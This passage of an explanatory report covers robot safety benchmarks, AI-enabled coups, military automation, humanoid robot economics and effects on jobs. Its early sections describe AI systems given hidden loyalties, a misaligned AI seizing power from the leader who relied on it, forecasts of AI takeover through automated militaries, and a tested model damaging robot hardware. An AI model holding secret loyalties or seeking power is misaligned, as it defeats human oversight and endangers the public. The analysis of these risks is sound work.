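A robot can also be dangerous while successfully doing an ordinary job. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) describes SafeVLA-Bench, which checks a simulated robot's whole movement against safety rules, as well as whether it finishes the task. Models that succeeded more than 90% of the time at tabletop tasks were unsafe in 18% to 28% of attempts. In a set of kitchen tasks, 38% to 56% of the successful attempts broke at least one safety rule. In a separate evaluation, researchers let a leading general-purpose model move a real robot's gripper directly,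 and stopped the tests after its actions damaged the hardware.

Newer models are trained specifically for these problems. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, introduces ASIMOV-Agentic, which tests whether a planning model refuses unsafe actions and asks for human help when it is uncertain. Parada describes the new planner, Gemini Robotics ER 2, as Google's safest robotics model so far at following safety limits and detecting people nearby. But Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), the model's official description, forbids its use in safety-critical work. *ARC* (2026), a proposal for certifying robots, also points out that ASIMOV-Agentic tests a model's behaviour and does not certify a whole robot or establish what it may do at a particular site.

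Nearly all these tests measure knowledge, obedience and care. They are useful because a robot that hands a child hot coffee is dangerous whatever its goals. They provide little evidence about deliberate misalignment, since an AI that wanted to hurt people would also benefit from knowing what injures them.

### Rulers who need fewer people

Robots could also help a person seize power, even if the AI that runs them does exactly what that person wants. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) starts from the fact that even dictators rely on military personnel and civil servants, who can refuse to cooperate. In August 1991, members of an elite KGB unit declined to storm the Russian parliament during an attempted coup, which collapsed within days.

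A simple calculation shows why numbers matter. Suppose that each person in a plot has a 1% chance of exposing it, independently of the others. A plot of 1,000 people stays secret with probability

$$0.99^{1000} \approx 0.00004$$

or about one in 23,000. With ten people the probability is 90%. Real soldiers don't decide independently, since many wait to see what others do, but a coup that needs fewer people clearly has fewer chances to fail in this way.

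Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar think that heads of state, military officials and the heads of leading AI companies are most likely to lead such a coup, and that it could happen even in an established democracy. *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group* (Wiblin, 2025) describes several routes. Plotters could turn an existing army's AI systems against the government, or a private group could build its own AI-controlled force. An elected leader could also use AI to gradually dismantle checks on power. Someone who helped develop the AI might give it a secret loyalty that others would struggle to detect.

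Much of this argument concerns software that plans, hacks and designs weapons. Robots matter most once someone has to hold buildings, patrol streets and arrest people. Drones can kill or frighten a crowd, but they can't search a block of flats or keep a railway running, and today's humanoids can't do these things reliably either. Anyone attempting a coup with robots would still need technicians, suppliers and many people willing to cooperate.

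Rival forces might also have their own AI, and designers could build military AI to refuse unlawful orders. A robot that reliably refused such orders would be a better safeguard than a frightened conscript. But that protection depends on who can change the software, since one central update could remove the refusals from every robot.

Ambitious people can also make misaligned AI more dangerous. A reader commenting on *AI-enabled coups* argues that a leader who uses AI to seize power has to trust it and can't easily use other people to keep it in check. If the AI has goals of its own, it could then take power for itself.

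### Military robots and promises of human control

Armed forces already use drones on a very large scale. Ukraine planned to buy about 4.5 million small attack drones in 2025. Defence was also the largest category in PitchBook's count of robotics funding that year. In July 2025, a Ukrainian brigade reported capturing Russian soldiers using only drones and ground robots. People controlled these machines remotely, as they do most military drones, so the attackers were out of danger but could still have refused to attack.

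That human role would shrink if one operator could direct hundreds of machines. Cotra expects every country to rely on a fully automated military if AI and robots ever become so good at producing more AI that human help only slows them down. She thinks AI could then easily take over the world if it tried. Her forecast concerns a much later stage of automation than that of today's drones.

The American and Chinese governments both say they want people to stay in control of AI. After President Trump and President Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed. According to China's account, quoted in Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military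 decisions made with AI. Voice of America (2026) reported that no written statement released after the talks contained that agreement.

Neither side has explained what "control" or "involved" would require. Either could mean that an officer approves each target, or that an officer approves one plan for a thousand drones and then watches a screen. Existing policies also allow different levels of human involvement. The US Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons, as revised in 2023, calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but does not require a person to approve every attack. In 2018 China supported a ban on fully autonomous weapons, but defined them so narrowly that a weapon people could switch off would not count.

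Even a strict rule that humans must control armed robots would do little to prevent a coup, because a president who ordered the robots to fire on protesters would be complying with it. To limit that danger, governments would have to restrict how many armed machines one person can command, or require approval from officials whom that person cannot dismiss.

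## What an hour of robot work costs and whether the investment can pay back

Companies will buy large numbers of robots for ordinary work only if the robots cost less than paying people to do it. At the prices Agility Robotics has published for its next humanoid, a robot that ran 120 hours a week and worked as fast as a person would cost about half as much per hour as an American warehouse worker. On a single shift, it would cost more per hour than the worker. No customer has yet published accounts showing that humanoids saved money. Investors value some of the makers at prices that only a huge rise in sales could justify.

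### A formula for the cost of robot work

The cost of getting one human hour's worth of work from a robot is

$$C = \frac{1}{r}\left(\frac{K/L + M + E}{H} + \frac{W}{N}\right)$$

where $K$ is the robot's price, $L$ its life in years, $M$ and $E$ the yearly cost of maintenance and energy, and $H$ the hours it works in a year. One supervisor earns $W$ an hour and looks after $N$ robots. Finally, $r$ is the robot's speed relative to a person, so a robot at half speed has $r = 0.5$ and needs two hours to do one hour's work.

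Suppose, for illustration, that a robot costs $60,000 and lasts four years, with $9,000 a year for maintenance and $500 for energy. It works 4,000 hours a year, and one supervisor at $40 an hour looks after ten robots. The machine costs $24,500 a year, or about $6.13 an hour, and supervision adds $4, so an hour of the robot's time costs about $10.13. If the robot works at half a person's speed, a human-equivalent hour costs $20.25.

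| Change to the half-speed example | Cost of a human-equivalent hour |
|---|---|
| None | $20.25 |
| Robot's price falls to $30,000 | $16.50 |
| Robot works 2,000 hours a year | $32.50 |
| Robot works at full human speed | $10.13 |
| One supervisor for every two robots | $52.25 |

Halving the robot's price saves less than $4 per human-equivalent hour, while needing a supervisor for every two robots adds $32. Supervision alone then costs $40 an hour, so the robot would be a poor bargain even if it were free. The missing figures on human help therefore matter a great deal. The formula leaves out installation, interest on the purchase price and the cost of anything the robot breaks.

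### What makers charge

Estimates of a humanoid robot's hourly cost differ by a factor of more than 15. Minevich (2026), in *Does a robot cost $2 or $35 an hour?*, compares $2 from the consultancy Roland Berger, $10 to $12 from the bank JPMorgan, and more than $35 in reports on early industrial use. The $2 is a running cost that covers energy, software, network and scheduled maintenance but not the robot itself, so it is little help in deciding whether to buy one.

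Agility's prices are more informative because the company had to explain them to investors before its stock-market listing. *Agility Robotics reports $1.8M revenue ahead of humanoid SPAC* (Crowe, 2026) gives two options for the new model, Digit v5. A customer can rent one for about $8,500 a month plus a $25,000 deployment fee, or buy one for about $200,000 plus $20,000 for deployment and $36,000 a year for software and maintenance. Over a five-year life, renting costs about $535,000 and buying about $400,000. These are planning figures, and actual contracts may differ.

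The table divides those totals by the hours worked. It leaves out the customer's own supervisors.

| Hours a week | Rented | Bought | Bought, at half human speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | $51 | $38 | $77 |
| 80 | $26 | $19 | $38 |
| 120 | $17 | $13 | $26 |

Agility compares its Digit robot with a worker who costs $30.50 an hour including benefits. *A warehouse robot's sticker price promises $2 an hour of labor* (Rojas, 2026) reports that a rented Digit that matches a person's pace costs less than that worker only if it works at least about 68 hours a week. For a purchased Digit, the threshold is about 50 hours. A warehouse with a single day shift therefore has no financial reason to use one, however reliable it is.

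The last column matters because JPMorgan estimates that it currently takes about two humanoids to match one worker. At half a worker's speed, a purchased Digit would have to work about 101 hours a week to break even. A rented one would have to work about 135, which is more than the 120 that Agility assumes. Agility has not published how many containers Digit moves in an hour, so outsiders cannot tell which column applies.

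Agility's investor material says that a buyer would recover the cost in about 1.1 years. 虎嗅网's *人形机器人公布价格与工时，但经济账尚未落定* (2026), an article on Huxiu, explains the calculation. Agility divides the $200,000 purchase price by the value of the labour that the robot replaces in a year, about 6,200 hours at $30.50:

$$\frac{200{,}000}{6{,}200 \times 30.50} \approx 1.06 \text{ years}$$

This leaves out the deployment fee and the $36,000 a year for software and maintenance. Putting them back gives

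$$\frac{220{,}000}{189{,}100 - 36{,}000} \approx 1.4 \text{ years}$$

which would still be an excellent investment. But the result depends heavily on the assumptions about hours and speed. At half human speed, payback takes about 3.8 years. At full speed on one 40-hour shift, it takes eight years, and the robot is supposed to last five.

The model also requires each robot to work about 31,000 hours in its lifetime. By September 2026, all of Agility's robots combined had logged a little over 65,000 hours, or roughly two lifetimes, and they were earlier versions. Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026), from an investment site, puts the number of Digit v5 robots built so far at about ten. Nobody can know yet how many of those will last five years.

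### What pilots add

The speed term can change greatly at one site, as it did for parcel-sorting robots made by the Chinese company Robotera. In tests at the company, they handled about 600 parcels an hour. At a China Post centre in Shenzhen, the rate dropped to about 100 because the light was dim and reflective, many parcels were soft or oddly shaped, and the robots lost their connections or stopped. Engineers worked there day and night for about half a year. The rate reached about 900 an hour by March 2026 and about 1,200 by the end of May, which matches the site's most skilled workers and exceeds the site average of just over 1,000.

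If each robot cost $10.13 an hour, as in the illustrative example, the cost of a human-equivalent hour would have fallen from about $100 to less than $9. That is encouraging, since most of the improvement presumably came from software and setup rather than new hardware. But the figure excludes six months of engineers' wages. Robotera can afford those if it can copy the result to other centres in a few days, but not if every centre needs another six months of engineering. By late May the company had more than 100 robots in over ten centres, so it has probably managed at least some copying.

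Apptronik's humanoid, Apollo, reached 96% of the human baseline in warehouse tests such as assembling kits of parts, according to 商傳媒's *物流巨頭GXO擴大自動化 擬引進千台人形機器人* (2026). Dividing the robot's hourly cost by 0.96 to account for its slower speed raises that cost by only 4%. But the tests covered selected tasks, and a full shift in a working warehouse is harder.

GXO, a logistics company that has used Digit since 2024, has the most experience of any customer. Its chief executive, Patrick Kelleher, told investors that humanoids had not yet produced a clear return. He expects one in a couple of years. His assessment is consistent with the calculation above, and it is among the better evidence available because he has little reason to understate the results of a technology that GXO is expanding.

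Some narrower machines may already earn back their cost. Nexithon Technologies cites a Chinese state-media report that Aitu's sewing robots separate pieces of fabric with 97% success and should pay for themselves in about 18 months, though the payback period is also an estimate. Huxiu found no project that has published its robots' cost, working hours, human interventions and savings together, and a buyer needs all four to use the formula.

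Rental prices don't reliably show what robot work costs either. Euronews' *Would you let a humanoid robot clean your home* (2026) gives a rate of €26 an hour for a humanoid cleaner, but a start-up may charge less than its costs to gain customers and collect training data.

### The sales that today's valuations need

Figure AI is the most valuable robotics start-up, at $39 billion. The sales needed to justify that price depend on what multiple of yearly sales investors will accept. Five is a reasonable figure for a successful manufacturer, and perhaps a generous one. If such a company kept 20% of its sales as profit, investors would be paying 25 times its yearly profit. On that basis Figure would need

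$$\frac{\$39 \text{ billion}}{5} = \$7.8 \text{ billion}$$

in yearly sales. At $60,000 a robot, that is 130,000 robots a year.

The research firm Smart Analytics Global estimates that the industry shipped 16,500 humanoids in the third quarter of 2026, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *What is a humanoid robot?* (2026). At that rate, it would ship 66,000 a year, so Figure alone would have to sell about twice as many as all makers now sell combined. The gap in revenue is wider. The investment bank Morgan Stanley expects the Chinese humanoid market, which makes up most of the world market, to reach $2 billion this year, The Rundown Robotics reports, and Figure would need about four times that amount.

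If Figure rented out its robots at Agility's rate of $102,000 a year, it would need about 76,000 in service, and each would bring in money every year instead of once. But Figure would have to pay to build the robots before it collected most of the rent.

Even 130,000 robots a year would only justify the price investors have already paid. For them to earn a return of 20% a year over five years, Figure would have to be worth about $97 billion by the end of that period, which at the same multiple means about 323,000 robots a year. A valuation of this size is a bet that Figure will become one of a few dominant makers in a much larger market. Such a bet can be rational even at quite low odds, but only a few of the companies that have attracted one can become dominant. Institutional Investor counts about 75 robotics "unicorns" (start-ups valued at $1 billion or more) that have raised money in the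 past three years, 45 of which reached that value in 2026.

Figure doesn't publish its accounts, but Agility now has to. It had sales of $1.8 million and an operating loss of $140 million in 2025, so its $2.5 billion valuation was about 1,400 times its sales. Its revenue in the first half of 2026 was $174,362, none of it from robot sales. Three or four robots would bring in roughly that much in six months at the new rental rate.

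For its valuation to equal five times sales, Agility would need $500 million in annual revenue, or about 4,900 rented robots. It plans to deploy about 800 of the new robots in 2027, then 7,000 by 2030 and as many as 25,000 by 2035. If Agility keeps to that plan, its valuation will look sensible before 2030, but little in its record so far suggests that it will keep to it.

Agility listed by merging with a SPAC, a shell company that raises money on the stock market and then looks for a business to merge with. A SPAC's shareholders can take their money back before the merger. Here they withdrew $261.8 million, according to Radar Digital's *Agility Robotics approves merger and prepares Nasdaq debut* (2026), and the deal raised about $465 million instead of the planned $620 million. The withdrawals are only weak evidence that investors doubted Agility's price, because many SPAC shareholders withdraw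 whatever the target is.

### Unitree, a maker that earns a profit

Unitree shows that a company can make money from humanoids and four-legged robots today. Yicai Global's *Unitree Drops as Profit Shrinks 17%, R&D Expenses Surge 250%* (2026) reports revenue of 1.8 billion yuan ($273 million) for the first nine months of 2026, up 56%. 胡's *增收不增利，宇树科技第三季度净利润环比下降49.55%* (2026) reports net profit of 387 million yuan.

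But 财新网's *宇树发布上市后首份财报 营收增速放缓、利润下降* (2026) reports that Unitree's robots go mainly to commercial shows and research, so most of its customers are not buying labour. An event organiser who rents out a dancing robot doesn't need it to cost less than a warehouse worker, so we can infer little about the cost of robot work from Unitree's profits.

Those profits are also under pressure. Quarterly gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of the products, fell from 58.4% to 50.6% during 2026, according to Z Finance's *宇树上市首份季报* (2026). Over nine months, gross profit grew by about 284 million yuan, while spending on research and sales grew by about 327 million. Much of the new research money goes on AI models and computing, which Unitree needs if its robots are to do more than put on performances. AgiBot has also overtaken Unitree in humanoid shipments, and prices of some robot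 models in China are falling.

Unitree sold shares at 150.80 yuan in August. They reached 1,100 on the first day of trading, fell to 404 by mid-October, and stood at 666 two weeks later. On 26 October the company was worth 465 times its profit over the previous year, compared with an average of 38.5 for makers of general equipment. Its profit would have to grow twelvefold to bring that ratio down to the average without a fall in the share price. Unitree warned investors that its valuation could drop if large-scale commercial use comes more slowly than expected.

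### Why orders are weak evidence of demand

Robot makers with little revenue often point to their orders. Humanoid, a two-year-old London company that builds wheeled robots, claims 34,000 pre-orders (Stanciuc, 2026, *London robotics startup Humanoid raises $152M Series A*). That is nearly as many robots as the whole industry shipped in the first nine months of 2026. At $60,000 each, they would be worth about $2 billion, while the company is valued at just over $1 billion.

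A "pre-order" can be anything from a contract with a large deposit to a letter saying that a firm would like some robots if they work. A factory manager loses nothing by signing such a letter and gains a place in the queue. The manager may sign with three makers and buy from one, so that the same job is counted in three order books. If only 5% of Humanoid's pre-orders became sales, it would sell 1,700 robots for about $100 million. That would be a good start for a young company, but it would not support the same conclusions about demand as the full pre-order total.

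Orders that sound firmer can have similar weaknesses. Agility advertises more than $300 million in "committed" orders for its Digit v5 robot. GeekWire found in the fine print that the full amount comes from one unnamed customer's three-year contract for 1,000 robots, and depends on Agility reaching certain milestones. Nexithon Technologies adds that the customer is a related party, meaning it has another connection with Agility, such as owning shares. The contract also comes with warrants (rights to buy shares at a fixed price) that take effect as the robots go into service. If the customer holds the warrants, they work like a discount and give it a reason to order that an ordinary warehouse operator wouldn't have.

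The contract implies a price of $100,000 per robot per year ($300 million spread over 1,000 robots and three years), which is very close to the advertised rent.

GXO's plan to use up to 1,000 Apollo robots over four years is a letter of intent that depends on successful trials, according to Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026). The first robots would arrive in late 2027. GXO also has agreements with Agility and Reflex Robotics. It can compare the three companies' robots and keep whichever works best, so the makers cannot all count on its business.

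### What the banks forecast

Bank forecasts are the usual source for claims about the size of the future market.

| Forecast | Size | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs, 2024 | $38 billion and 1.4 million robots a year by 2035 | cheaper parts, faster progress in AI |
| Morgan Stanley, 2025 | about $5 trillion a year and over 1 billion robots in use by 2050 | slow adoption until the mid-2030s, then rapid; about 90% in industry and commerce |
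| Morgan Stanley, 2026, China only | $2 billion in 2026, $15 billion by 2030 | shipments of 50,000 in 2026 |

Goldman's forecast implies an average price of about $27,000 per robot. If the industry ships around 54,000 humanoids in 2026 (the first nine months plus a fourth quarter like the third), shipments would have to grow by about 44% a year to reach the forecast 1.4 million in 2035. They are now growing several times faster than that, so the number of robots is plausible, but this doesn't show that the robots will be doing paid work.

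Morgan Stanley's $5 trillion figure requires much bolder assumptions. One way to reach it is to sell 100 million robots a year at $50,000 each, which would sustain a fleet of a billion if each robot lasted ten years. Sales would have to grow about 37% a year for 24 years, and few products have grown that fast for so long. At 25% a year, sales in 2050 would be about 11 million robots instead of 100 million.

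The banks have so far revised their forecasts heavily. Goldman's 2024 forecast for 2035 was more than six times its previous one of $6 billion. Morgan Stanley began 2026 expecting 14,000 humanoids in China that year, then raised this to 28,000 and again to 50,000, which now looks about right. That should make sceptics less certain, but a forecast of one year's shipments, mostly for entertainment and research, is very little evidence of whether there will be useful work for a billion robots by 2050.

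Banks also gain more from a forecast of $5 trillion than from one of $5 billion, because they earn fees when robot companies sell shares and their clients trade more in sectors that are in the news. This incentive exists even though rules separate a bank's analysts from the staff who arrange share sales, and the analysts may believe their forecasts.

### Bubble or young industry

The Chinese government, which has strongly promoted humanoids, was among the first to warn of a bubble. In November 2025 a spokeswoman for China's planning agency said the country had more than 150 humanoid makers, over half of them start-ups or newcomers from other industries. She warned that too many similar products could flood the market and squeeze out research. Officials had already seen many electric-car and solar-panel makers build similar products and cut prices until few earned a profit.

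The events of 2026 partly support the warning. Prices of some models have fallen and Unitree's margins have shrunk, yet investors have continued to value more startups at $1 billion or more. Much of the demand also comes from the boom itself, since robot makers and publicly funded centres buy humanoids to record training data for other humanoids. If investment slowed, the makers would lose those orders just when they needed them.

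It is unclear how large that part of the demand is. Based on visits to suppliers, HSBC analyst Helen Fang estimates that about half of Chinese demand comes from factories, 30% from government and private programmes, and 20% from exhibitions. Counterpoint's shipment data put manufacturing at only 13% worldwide. Alex Zhou, who founded the robot-hand maker LinkerBot, estimates that only a few thousand of the approximately 20,000 humanoids installed in 2025 were actually working, which is closer to Counterpoint's figure. Suppliers may count a robot as factory demand even if the factory bought it only to try it.

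The other side has a good argument too. New industries usually lose money for years, and Amazon took nine to make its first annual profit. Costs also tend to fall with experience. Solar panels, for example, have become roughly 20% cheaper with each doubling of the total number produced. If Digit followed the same curve, the number of doublings needed to bring its price from $200,000 to $60,000 would be

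$$\frac{\ln(60{,}000/200{,}000)}{\ln(0.8)} \approx 5.4$$

or about 42 times the starting output. Counting from its first 1,000 robots, Agility would get there at 42,000, well beyond its plan for 2035. A Chinese maker that already builds thousands a year would get there much sooner, and many of them sell below that price already.

But this argument applies only to some losses. A maker that earns money on each robot but spends more than that on research can become profitable by selling more robots, while one that must send an engineer with every robot loses more as it grows, until its software improves. Unitree is in the better position, with a gross margin above 50%, although it has yet to show the same margin on robots that do factory work. There are no public figures for most American makers.

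Share prices can also be in a bubble when the technology works. Amazon's shares lost more than 90% of their value after the dot-com boom, but it became one of the largest companies in the world, while many of its rivals disappeared. Humanoid makers look likely to follow the same pattern. The robots' hourly costs are close enough to wages that some uses should pay within a few years at sites that run day and night, but that early market is far too small to support so many highly valued companies.

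A fall in valuations would do the most harm to companies that still depend on investors. Agility used about $100 million in cash in 2025, so the money from its listing would last a little over four years at that rate, and less if it expands production as planned. Start-ups that need a new funding round every year or two have less time. Tesla could keep funding Optimus from its car business, and Unitree could support itself through sales to laboratories and theme parks.

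## What robots do to jobs and wages

When a robot can do a task for less money than a worker, an employer has a reason to replace the worker. Total employment may still rise, because cheaper production can raise sales and create other work. Studies of factory robots find job losses in the United States, no overall loss in Germany and gains in Japan. The effects of newer machines are only starting to show. Robotaxis may already be taking some trips from human drivers, and Amazon reportedly expects robots to let it hire far fewer people than it otherwise would.

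### How a firm can gain jobs while its industry loses them

A welding robot takes a task away from welders, which economists call displacement. It also lowers the cost of making the product, so the firm can cut the price, sell more, and hire people for the tasks the robot can't do. Some of these tasks are new, such as programming and repairing the robot. Economists can't tell from theory alone which of these effects is larger.

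Suppose ten firms each employ 100 people and make 1,000 chairs a month. One buys robots and then needs only 60 people to make 1,000 chairs a month. It cuts its price and doubles its sales. Some of the new customers would not otherwise have bought a chair, but most would have bought from the other nine firms.

| | Chairs before | Workers before | Chairs after | Workers after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
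| Firm with robots | 1,000 | 100 | 2,000 | 120 |
| Nine rivals | 9,000 | 900 | 8,400 | 840 |
| Industry | 10,000 | 1,000 | 10,400 | 960 |

The firm with robots has 20% more workers, but the industry as a whole has 4% fewer. Industry employment would have stayed the same if the lower price had raised total sales by 8% instead of 4%.

In *Competing with Robots*, Acemoglu, Lelarge and Restrepo studied 55,390 French manufacturers between 2010 and 2015. Only 598 bought robots, but they were mostly large firms and employed about a fifth of all the workers. Hours worked grew about 10.9% more at these firms than at similar firms that didn't buy any. A ten-percentage-point rise in robot adoption by a firm's competitors was associated with a 2.5% fall in its own employment. Across an industry, a 20-point rise in adoption was associated with a 1.6% fall in employment in a preliminary version of the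 study, and a 3.2% fall according to a Robohub article about the published version.

Firms that were going to grow anyway may be more likely to buy robots. So a company's report that it hired more people after automating may well be true, but it is weak evidence of how robots affect jobs in general.

### Why American and German results differ

To capture effects beyond single firms, economists compare regions. Nobody counts robots town by town, so they estimate each region's exposure from its industries:

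$$\text{exposure}_r = \sum_j s_{jr}\,\frac{\Delta R_j}{L_j}$$

Here $s_{jr}$ is the share of region $r$'s workers who worked in industry $j$ at the start, $\Delta R_j$ is the number of robots that industry added nationally, and $L_j$ is its original workforce. If carmakers added 100 robots per thousand workers and 5% of a region's workers made cars, carmaking alone would give the region an exposure of five robots per thousand workers.

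*Robots and Jobs* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2020) applied this approach to the United States and found that one more robot per thousand workers lowered the share of the population in work by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42%. *How many jobs do robots really replace?* (Dizikes, 2020) reports that the study covers 722 local labour markets from 1990 to 2007. It adds that each robot replaced about 6.6 jobs locally but 3.3 nationally, because cheaper goods helped other places and industries. American firms added about one robot per thousand workers between 1993 and 2007, so these percentages are also roughly the total effect over those years. The effect was small nationally, but the losses were much larger in places like Detroit.

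*The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues, 2021) applied the same method to 402 German regions from 1994 to 2014. Each additional robot was associated with 1.7 fewer manufacturing jobs and 2.0 more jobs elsewhere, mostly in services sold to other firms. The net gain of 0.3 jobs is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Even with the wider of the study's two error estimates, the 95% range runs from about four jobs lost per robot to almost five gained, which excludes the local loss of 6.6 jobs per robot estimated for the United States.

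German institutions probably account for part of the gap. Firing people is costly in Germany, and workers in exposed regions were more likely to stay at their original plant, often in a better job. Displacement was concentrated where unions were weaker. Exports may matter too. The growth in services came from robots in car factories, and German carmakers sell much of their output abroad, so some of the lost jobs may have been at foreign rivals.

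In Germany, young people did most of the adjusting to robots. They found fewer openings in manufacturing and started in services instead, and more of them went to university. Among existing workers, those who stayed at their plant earned more, while those who had to leave earned considerably less. An average effect near zero can therefore include large losses for some people.

Results from Asia also conflict. The review *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) describes a Japanese study by Adachi, Kawaguchi and Saito that used changes in robot prices. Cheaper robots raised employment in the industries that bought them, because output grew enough to more than offset the jobs displaced. In China, *How Do Workers Adjust to Robots?* (2022), by Osea Giuntella, Yi Lu and Tianyi Wang, found that a typical (one standard deviation) increase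 in exposure to robots lowered employment by about 7.5% and hourly earnings by about 9%, with the largest effects on less educated workers. Neither study covers humanoids, which are still too few in Chinese factories to show up in employment statistics.

### Why general-purpose robots may be different

The robots in these studies were mostly fixed arms, and 70% of the American ones were in four manufacturing industries. In *How exposed is work to robotics?*, Sartor, Seamans and Thompson (2026) estimate which jobs would be exposed if robots could generalise across tasks and places. They had a language model rate how closely 16 robot capabilities relate to 52 human abilities, then weighted the ratings by how much each of 774 occupations uses those abilities. Exposure is highest in construction, farming, transport and production. It is higher in low-wage jobs than in well-paid ones, whereas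 exposure to AI chatbots is higher in well-paid jobs.

These scores are an upper bound, not a forecast, because they don't account for cost, regulation or what robots can do today. Airline pilots, for example, rank 14th, though few people expect robots to replace them soon.

The German result looks less reassuring for general-purpose robots, because the business services that added jobs there include cleaning and security, which such robots might also do. The adjustment also took 20 years and happened largely through young people choosing other careers. Factories install robot arms one at a time, but a software update could enable thousands of existing robots to do a new job within days, leaving workers much less time to adjust. This is only a possibility for now, because robot models still fail at most unfamiliar tasks and setting up a new site can take months.

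### Amazon's warehouses

In October 2025 the *New York Times* reported on internal Amazon documents about automation. As The Independent's *Amazon ‘plans to replace more than half a million workers with robots,’* summarises them, robots could let the company avoid hiring more than 160,000 people in the United States by 2027 and more than 600,000 over about a decade. The larger figure is about half its current US workforce. Fortune (2025) adds that Amazon expected to save about 30 cents on each item it picks, packs and delivers, and aimed to automate 75% of its operations.

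Amazon replied that the documents reflected one team's view, not its overall hiring strategy, and that it was hiring 250,000 people for the holiday season. Seasonal hiring, though, is weak evidence of staffing in 2033. The documents describe jobs that Amazon would not create as its sales grow, so even if they are accurate, the effect might never appear as layoffs. People in warehouse towns would find it harder to notice than layoffs, and it would mainly affect those looking for their first job there.

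The average Amazon site now has about 670 workers, the fewest in 16 years, although a shift toward smaller sites could also lower that average. An Amazon interviewee told Fortune in November 2025 that a highly robotic warehouse could have "a thousand [employees] or more", because it would handle more orders and need people for errors and repairs. Both claims can be true, since a busy robotic site may employ many people even if Amazon needs fewer people per parcel.

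Robots also affect how often and how badly warehouse workers get hurt. *Lucy and the chocolate factory* (Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran, 2024) found 40% fewer severe injuries (those that make people miss work, such as broken bones) at Amazon's robotic warehouses than at its traditional ones, but 77% more non-severe injuries. If a traditional warehouse had 30 injuries of each kind a year, a robotic one would have 18 severe and 53 non-severe injuries, raising the total from 60 to 71.

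Burtch and colleagues attribute the increase at least partly to a faster pace. George Mason University's *Warehouse automation hasn’t made workers safer* (2025) reports that some workers at robotic sites had to pick items two to three times as fast as workers elsewhere, and that many found the work less exhausting but far more repetitive. Managers set the pace, so they could keep most of the safety benefit by slowing it or rotating workers between tasks. Evidence from other industries is more favourable. *Robots and the Public Finance of Disability Insurance* (2026) cites research that links robots to better self-reported health and less work disability, though some people who lose jobs to robots end up on disability benefits.

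### Robotaxis and human drivers

Gridwise, a company that tracks the earnings of Uber and Lyft drivers, studied five American metropolitan areas with robotaxis. Trips per hour fell 5.3% in those areas in the fourth quarter of 2025, compared with 2.6% nationwide, according to The Rideshare Guy's *Gridwise Data Shows AVs Starting to Bite Into Human Rideshare*. In Los Angeles they fell nearly 10%. For a driver who makes 80 trips a week, the difference between a 5.3% decline and a 2.6% decline is about two trips a week.

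Even that gap may have other causes, since Gridwise says in *Robotaxis are active in more cities than ever* that it can't separate the effect of robotaxis from other changes in those markets. Over two years, the share of fares that Uber and Lyft kept fell by 17.6% in the robotaxi cities and rose by 6.9% nationwide, while bonus pay per trip nearly tripled. The platforms may have given up some of their income to keep drivers. That was apparently not enough in Los Angeles, where drivers have worked and earned less overall since Waymo arrived, according to *Waymo may be reshaping the economics for LA Uber and Lyft drivers* (Tidmarsh, 2026).

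Some robotaxi trips are probably new. YipitData's *Uber Riders Who Adopted Waymo Grew Total Rideshare Trips 11.0%* (2026) compares established Uber customers in three markets. Those who started using Waymo took 11% more trips in total, and their Uber trips fell at nearly the same rate as everyone else's. If Waymo had mainly taken trips from Uber, their Uber trips should have fallen faster. But the sample had only 268 Waymo users, all of whom rode unusually often.

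A robotaxi fleet still needs cleaners, mechanics, remote assistants and people to rescue stuck cars. *Modeling the operational and labor costs of autonomous robotaxi services* (Kaplan, Nurullaeva and Helveston, 2024) presents a cost model of such a fleet. *Driverless taxis still need workers, and that may shape robotaxi economics* (Salvador, 2026) reports that the model implies 57% to 76% fewer frontline jobs than traditional taxis, with somewhat better pay in those that remain. At those rates, a city with 1,000 taxi jobs would keep 240 to 430. Some former Lyft drivers already clean and service Waymo's cars, according to *Former Lyft Drivers Now Doing Menial Tasks for Their Waymo Overlords* (Landymore, 2026). Drivers used to choosing their own hours may not want depot shifts, even at higher pay.

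### Remote operators and people who record training data

Teleoperating robots and recording training data for them are jobs that barely existed a few years ago, and both employ few people so far. Generalist AI used half a million hours of recordings for GEN-1, which 250 people working full time could produce in about a year. Waymo has only about one remote assistant on duty for every 43 cars. Demand for these workers could grow quickly with the number of robots, but developers are trying to reduce the human help each robot needs, and they can use recordings of people helping robots as training data to do so.

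Teleoperation also lets employers move physical work to countries with lower wages. The news site Rest of World reported in 2025 that workers in Manila monitor robots that restock shelves in Japanese convenience stores, and take control when a robot drops something. Each worker monitors about 50 robots and earns roughly $250 to $315 a month. A Japanese shop may therefore save money even if its robots are unreliable, and local shelf-stackers compete partly with workers abroad. Labour law so far barely addresses who is responsible for such a worker's hours, or for an accident the worker causes in another country.

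### Labour shortages and ageing

Robots do less harm to workers where employers can't fill jobs. In *Demographics and Automation* (2022), Acemoglu and Restrepo found that countries whose workforces age faster adopt more robots, and that ageing accounts for about a third of the differences in adoption between countries. This may help explain why the number of robots in a country is a poor guide to its unemployment.

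Nursing homes are a useful test because robots there work among people. Karen Eggleston, Yong Suk Lee and Toshiaki Iizuka (2021) studied Japanese nursing homes and found that those with robots employed more care workers, mostly on flexible contracts. The robots helped with tasks such as lifting and monitoring residents but could not do the whole job, and robots that could might affect employment differently.

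"Shortage" can also mean that an employer can't find people at the wage it offers. A 2021 internal Amazon memo, published by the news site Recode in 2022, warned that the company could run out of people to hire for its American warehouses by 2024. High staff turnover was a major reason, and better pay or slower work would have reduced it. Robots are an alternative to raising wages. *Minimum Wages and the Rise of the Robots* (2026), which uses American factory data from 1992 to 2021, finds that a 10% higher minimum wage raises robot adoption by about 8%. This is a relative increase from a low starting point, so if 1% of factories would have adopted robots anyway, the higher minimum wage would raise that to 1.08%.

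### Who receives the gains

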